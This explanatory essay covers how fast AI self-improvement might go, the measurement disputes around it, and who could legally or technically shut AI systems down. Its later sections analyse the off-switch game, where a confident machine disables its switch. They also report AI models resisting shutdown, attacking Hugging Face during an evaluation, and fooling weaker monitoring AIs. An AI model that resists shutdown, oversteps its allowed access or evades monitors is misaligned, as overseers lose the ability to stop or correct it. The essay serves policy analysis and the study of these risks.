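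新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, describes a scenario in which AI never exceeds human level but the number of copies grows tenfold a year, from a thousand to 100 million in five years. The paper's team, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, argues that so many fast-thinking copies sharing what they know would amount to superintelligence, though it also lists six obstacles. If the team is right, more hardware alone could produce superintelligence, and a rule triggered by self-improvement would never apply.

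### When gains feed on themselves

Progress at sixteen times the pace would be startling, but it would be a single jump. The San Francisco consensus is that progress will keep accelerating after that. Whether it would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Let r be the number of times it doubles each time cumulative research doubles. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does the research at a speed proportional to its efficiency, it works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

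If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the work.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

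| r | Second doubling takes | Five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years |

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research group Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Both estimates predate today's agents, and a chess program is a doubtful guide to a language model. Nobody knows whether the loop would speed up, and the central guess of 1.2 only slightly favours it.

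The queue for chips also matters here because the formula assumes that doubling AI effort doubles useful research. If useful research instead grows as the 0.4 power of effort, then even with r at 2, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 29% less time. Historical estimates of r already include some of this loss, because human teams grew during the years studied. But those teams grew slowly, so a sudden jump to a million agents would probably cause a larger loss.

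The formula also leaves out the research that people still do. Improvements in AI speed up only the part that AI does, so the loop is weaker today than any row of the table implies. It would get stronger as people handed more of the work to AI.

### The case for slow progress

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the boom in solar power, thinks the forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. In September he set out a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Two months later he had data from inside the companies to discuss.

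Many forecasts of runaway AI rely on METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extending that kind of benchmark to the best models of 1 September gives tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. He puts this at 133 times the length OpenAI's agents manage on real internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google's manage (about 9 minutes). He also finds that the gap is widening.

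His explanation is convincing. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, so it favours problems with clear answers, but real research is messier. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness because it concerns well-specified tasks.

But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard here. If enough of the tasks people hand over are impossible or badly described, no agent will reach it. A lab can also try again. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its failures are independent, three attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success. Real failures aren't independent, because the same model tends to get stuck in the same place, and somebody has to spot the attempt that worked. But where a test can easily do that, as in Schmidt's example of the sleeping programmer, an unreliable agent may still be very useful.

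So the disagreement is about how much of AI research a computer can grade. People may remain the bottleneck in deciding which line of work will matter in two years, long after agents have taken over the coding, because those decisions are harder to score than a reduction in the cost of a training run.

Those who expect fast progress point out that no such bottleneck has appeared. Lorica reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's work that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation and says the estimates could be wrong. AI would have to progress from tasks of a few hours to entire research programmes in that time, and OpenAI's figures are rising fast but are still far from that level.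 Naam's data is a good reason to doubt the date, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is moving toward self-improvement, since the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

Better measurement may not settle the argument soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's late-November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

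### Whether there is a moment to act

Schmidt said in 2024 that no single day would mark the change, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone decided to act once r rose above 1, when the loop begins to speed up. In the table, the second doubling takes 14.3 months if r is 0.8 and 10.7 months if r is 1.2. Progress is slowing in the first case and accelerating in the second, but METR, with access few outsiders have ever had, could only estimate that Anthropic's pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. With measurements that rough, nobody could distinguish the two cases until several doublings had passed.

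Waiting for better data becomes riskier as the process speeds up. If r is 2, the fifth doubling takes only three months, barely longer than the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, though it said only that this was plausible. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

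A gradual process still includes decisions made on specific dates. Companies decide when to start a training run, when researchers may use the new model to build the next one, which is where Anthropic put its 14-day wait, and which code changes no longer need a person. If Google's 88% falls to 50% and then to 10%, it will be because managers approved each step, and the company could be required to stop and justify continuing at any of those approvals.

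Any numerical threshold for self-improvement would be arbitrary, as a speed limit is, and nothing visible would happen when a company passed it. Such a threshold would be easy to monitor but also easy to change, especially for a company that believes it is six months ahead of its rivals.

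## Could anyone pull the plug?

To switch off a dangerous AI system, someone has to notice that it has crossed the threshold, someone needs the authority to act, and the system has to stop and stay stopped. Schmidt's metaphor of a hand on the plug is mostly about stopping the system, and it suggests one machine in one room.

Cutting the power would have stopped a computer in 1951, when Alan Turing discussed the idea in a radio address. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the address, in which he imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A modern model is a file of weights that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run, so cutting the power to one building stops only the copies running there.

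Self-improvement is hard to notice because it is gradual, and it may be hard to notice even after something has gone badly wrong. In *Infinite Potential*, the American think tank RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack.

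### Where the copies are

A model still in training at one site is the easiest to stop. Its developer can end the run in minutes and, because training software regularly saves its progress, resume later from the last saved copy. No customers depend on the model yet, so the main cost is idle computers. If a company has 100,000 chips that would rent for $2 an hour each, a halt costs $4.8 million a day, or about $200 million over six weeks, less whatever the chips earn on other work. But the saved copy also makes the stop easy for a new manager or a thief to reverse.

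A model that serves customers runs as many copies across many data centres, some of them owned by cloud companies. The developer can withdraw it everywhere at once without cutting the power, though this would disrupt customers' work. A programmer can go back to an older model, but a hospital that had come to rely on AI might have no staff left who could do the work without it. People will therefore be most reluctant to unplug the systems that do the most for them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), warns that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive" as economies become entangled with AI.

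Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the maker of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious chokepoint, since a large model needs a lot of chips. A government could order data centres on its territory to stop running a model, but copies abroad or on private machines would keep running. Anyone who complied would have to replace a system that those who refused could still use.

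### Who has the authority

A company can switch off its own model whenever it likes, but it's much less clear that anyone else can force it to. When members of Congress proposed a shutdown law in July 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI said no law guaranteed that AI companies could shut their systems down, Computer Weekly reported.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to write down when they would use it, which left the choice of threshold largely to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting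 that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person in charge can stop them in a safe state with a button or similar control. But "high-risk" mostly describes uses, such as hiring or medical devices. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act treats a model as a component of a system and gives the makers of each very different duties. Stopping a hospital's diagnostic tool would leave the model inside it running everywhere else. A separate article lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusing. That power is closer to unplugging AI, but it applies to models sold in Europe, not to training in California.

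Among company promises, OpenAI's comes nearest to Schmidt's idea. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines the "critical" level of self-improvement as fully automated AI research. One sign would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but dropped the promise to do so alone when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Amodei later pledged to stop if nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would decide whether that was the case.

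The shutdown law before Congress would take some of this out of companies' hands. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were proposing it days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large model they host for others. They would have to maintain the ability to shut it down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after any of these incidents:

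- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing goals its developer or operator didn't intend

Self-improvement isn't on the list, so a system that redesigned itself exactly as its owner wished would not qualify, however quickly it improved. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is an awkward gap because OpenAI's models had attacked the startup Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to Semafor.

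The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. A company that believed it was weeks from superintelligence might pay rather than comply, although the government could also take it to court.

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would let ministers take a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports a similar proposal in the House of Lords. An order to a data centre would stop a downloaded model running there even if its maker was abroad, but ministers could only order shutdowns inside Britain.

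### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already used a law written for other purposes to cut off access to AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

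In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department can impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect, as it did for chip sales to China. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. A Harvard Law Review essay also calls the regulations a strained fit.

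The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, and it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

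Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government got a concession before it reversed course, so the episode can't show how long the government would have held out without one.

The episode showed that the US government can cut off customers worldwide from a hosted model in an evening, at least when the company obeys. It did not show whether the government could stop self-improvement. The order, as Anthropic described it, restricted foreigners' access, so American employees could legally have kept using the models for AI research, the activity Schmidt worries about. The government was also reacting to what people might do with the models, and the models did nothing to stay on.

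The disruption was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working, but American exports may suffer in the longer term. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said overseas customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Some of those customers will presumably choose downloaded models instead, because nobody else can switch those off.

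The order has also changed how other companies behave. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The administration finished a "voluntary" framework in August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models it covers was still unclear. The government has shown that it can intervene, but it hasn't published the criteria for doing so.

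### When copies have spread

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what governments could do if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer considered three last resorts: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable, all carried huge uncertainties and the danger of catastrophic collateral damage, and nuclear retaliation was possible.

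*How to kill a rogue AI* reports that undersea cables carry 97% of the world's internet traffic, but that there are too many cables and alternative routes for anyone to cut the whole network. Using an electromagnetic pulse instead is at least technically possible. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton nuclear bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse damaged street lights in Hawaii. But a pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also hit hospitals and power grids, and one explosion wouldn't cover the planet.

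These are remedies for a very late stage. Guarding the weights beforehand is far cheaper, and it preserves the option of an ordinary shutdown.

### A system that resists

Stephanopoulos had asked whether a self-improving system might counter efforts to unplug it. It might, even without a survival instinct, because staying on would help it achieve its goal, just as stealing power helps the machine in Schmidt's hospital story. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, has said that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

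Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would not disable its off switch. In their game, a machine with a plan can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do whatever the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. The machine therefore defers to the person if the person knows the plan's true value, because the person would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

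Now suppose the machine is 90% sure the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time. Acting yields 9 − 2 = 7. If the machine defers, the person approves a good plan four times in five, which adds 7.2, and approves a bad one one time in five, which subtracts 0.4. The total is 6.8, so the machine does better by disabling the switch and acting.

| How sure the machine is | Acting without asking | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
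|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% (it then switches itself off) |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine is sometimes right not to defer to people. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But as a machine becomes more capable, it may come to rate its owners' judgment as little better than the toddler's.

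The numbers here are for people who err equally often whatever is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly in unimportant decisions, which makes deferring more attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

A more serious limitation is that the machine in the game has the same goal as the person, while the machine in Schmidt's hospital story has only the goal of learning. An order to stop would tell it nothing about whether its plan would help it learn, so it would have no reason to defer. Semafor noted that researchers have already caught AI models trying to resist shutdown.

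Schmidt proposed using a second AI system to police the first. This makes sense for detecting trouble, since agents produce far more work than people can read, and checking work is often easier than doing it. But a clever system might fool a much weaker watcher, and an equally capable watcher would itself need watching. Two watchers that each miss 10% of bad behaviour would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent. If they had learned from the same data, they might miss nearly the same 10%. Someone also has to decide whether the watcher can shut the system down without a person's approval. Waiting for approval may delay the shutdown until it is too late, but letting the watcher act alone gives an AI control over the shutdown.

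### Pulling a rival's plug

A government has no legal authority over a data centre in a rival country, so to stop an AI there it would have to sabotage the system or threaten to. Schmidt helped write the best-known case for this approach, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out in March 2025, three months after his ABC interview. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

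Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing for AI dominance endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of what it builds. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has good reason not to try. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference with training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, and they want states to stabilise it with inspections and jointly controlled off-switches.

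One strategy the paper rejects, a voluntary halt once AI crosses a danger threshold, is very close to Schmidt's own proposal. It argues that mutual restraint is implausible because armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

*Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, argues that deterrence has some promise but could lead to military escalation. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. It also doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down.

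Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that fortifying a project isn't practical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree not to fortify, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

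That answer works well for bunkers but less well for computer security. The same paper urges developers to protect their model weights from terrorists and thieves, and many of the measures that keep out thieves also keep out foreign saboteurs. So a company could make itself hard to sabotage without meaning to upset the balance.

Deterrence also requires rivals to know what is happening inside each other's projects. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's pace only roughly. A spy agency would have to make a similar judgement from intercepted messages, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project. If the agency judged correctly, successful threats would hold back both sides, including the United States, which Schmidt says must win.
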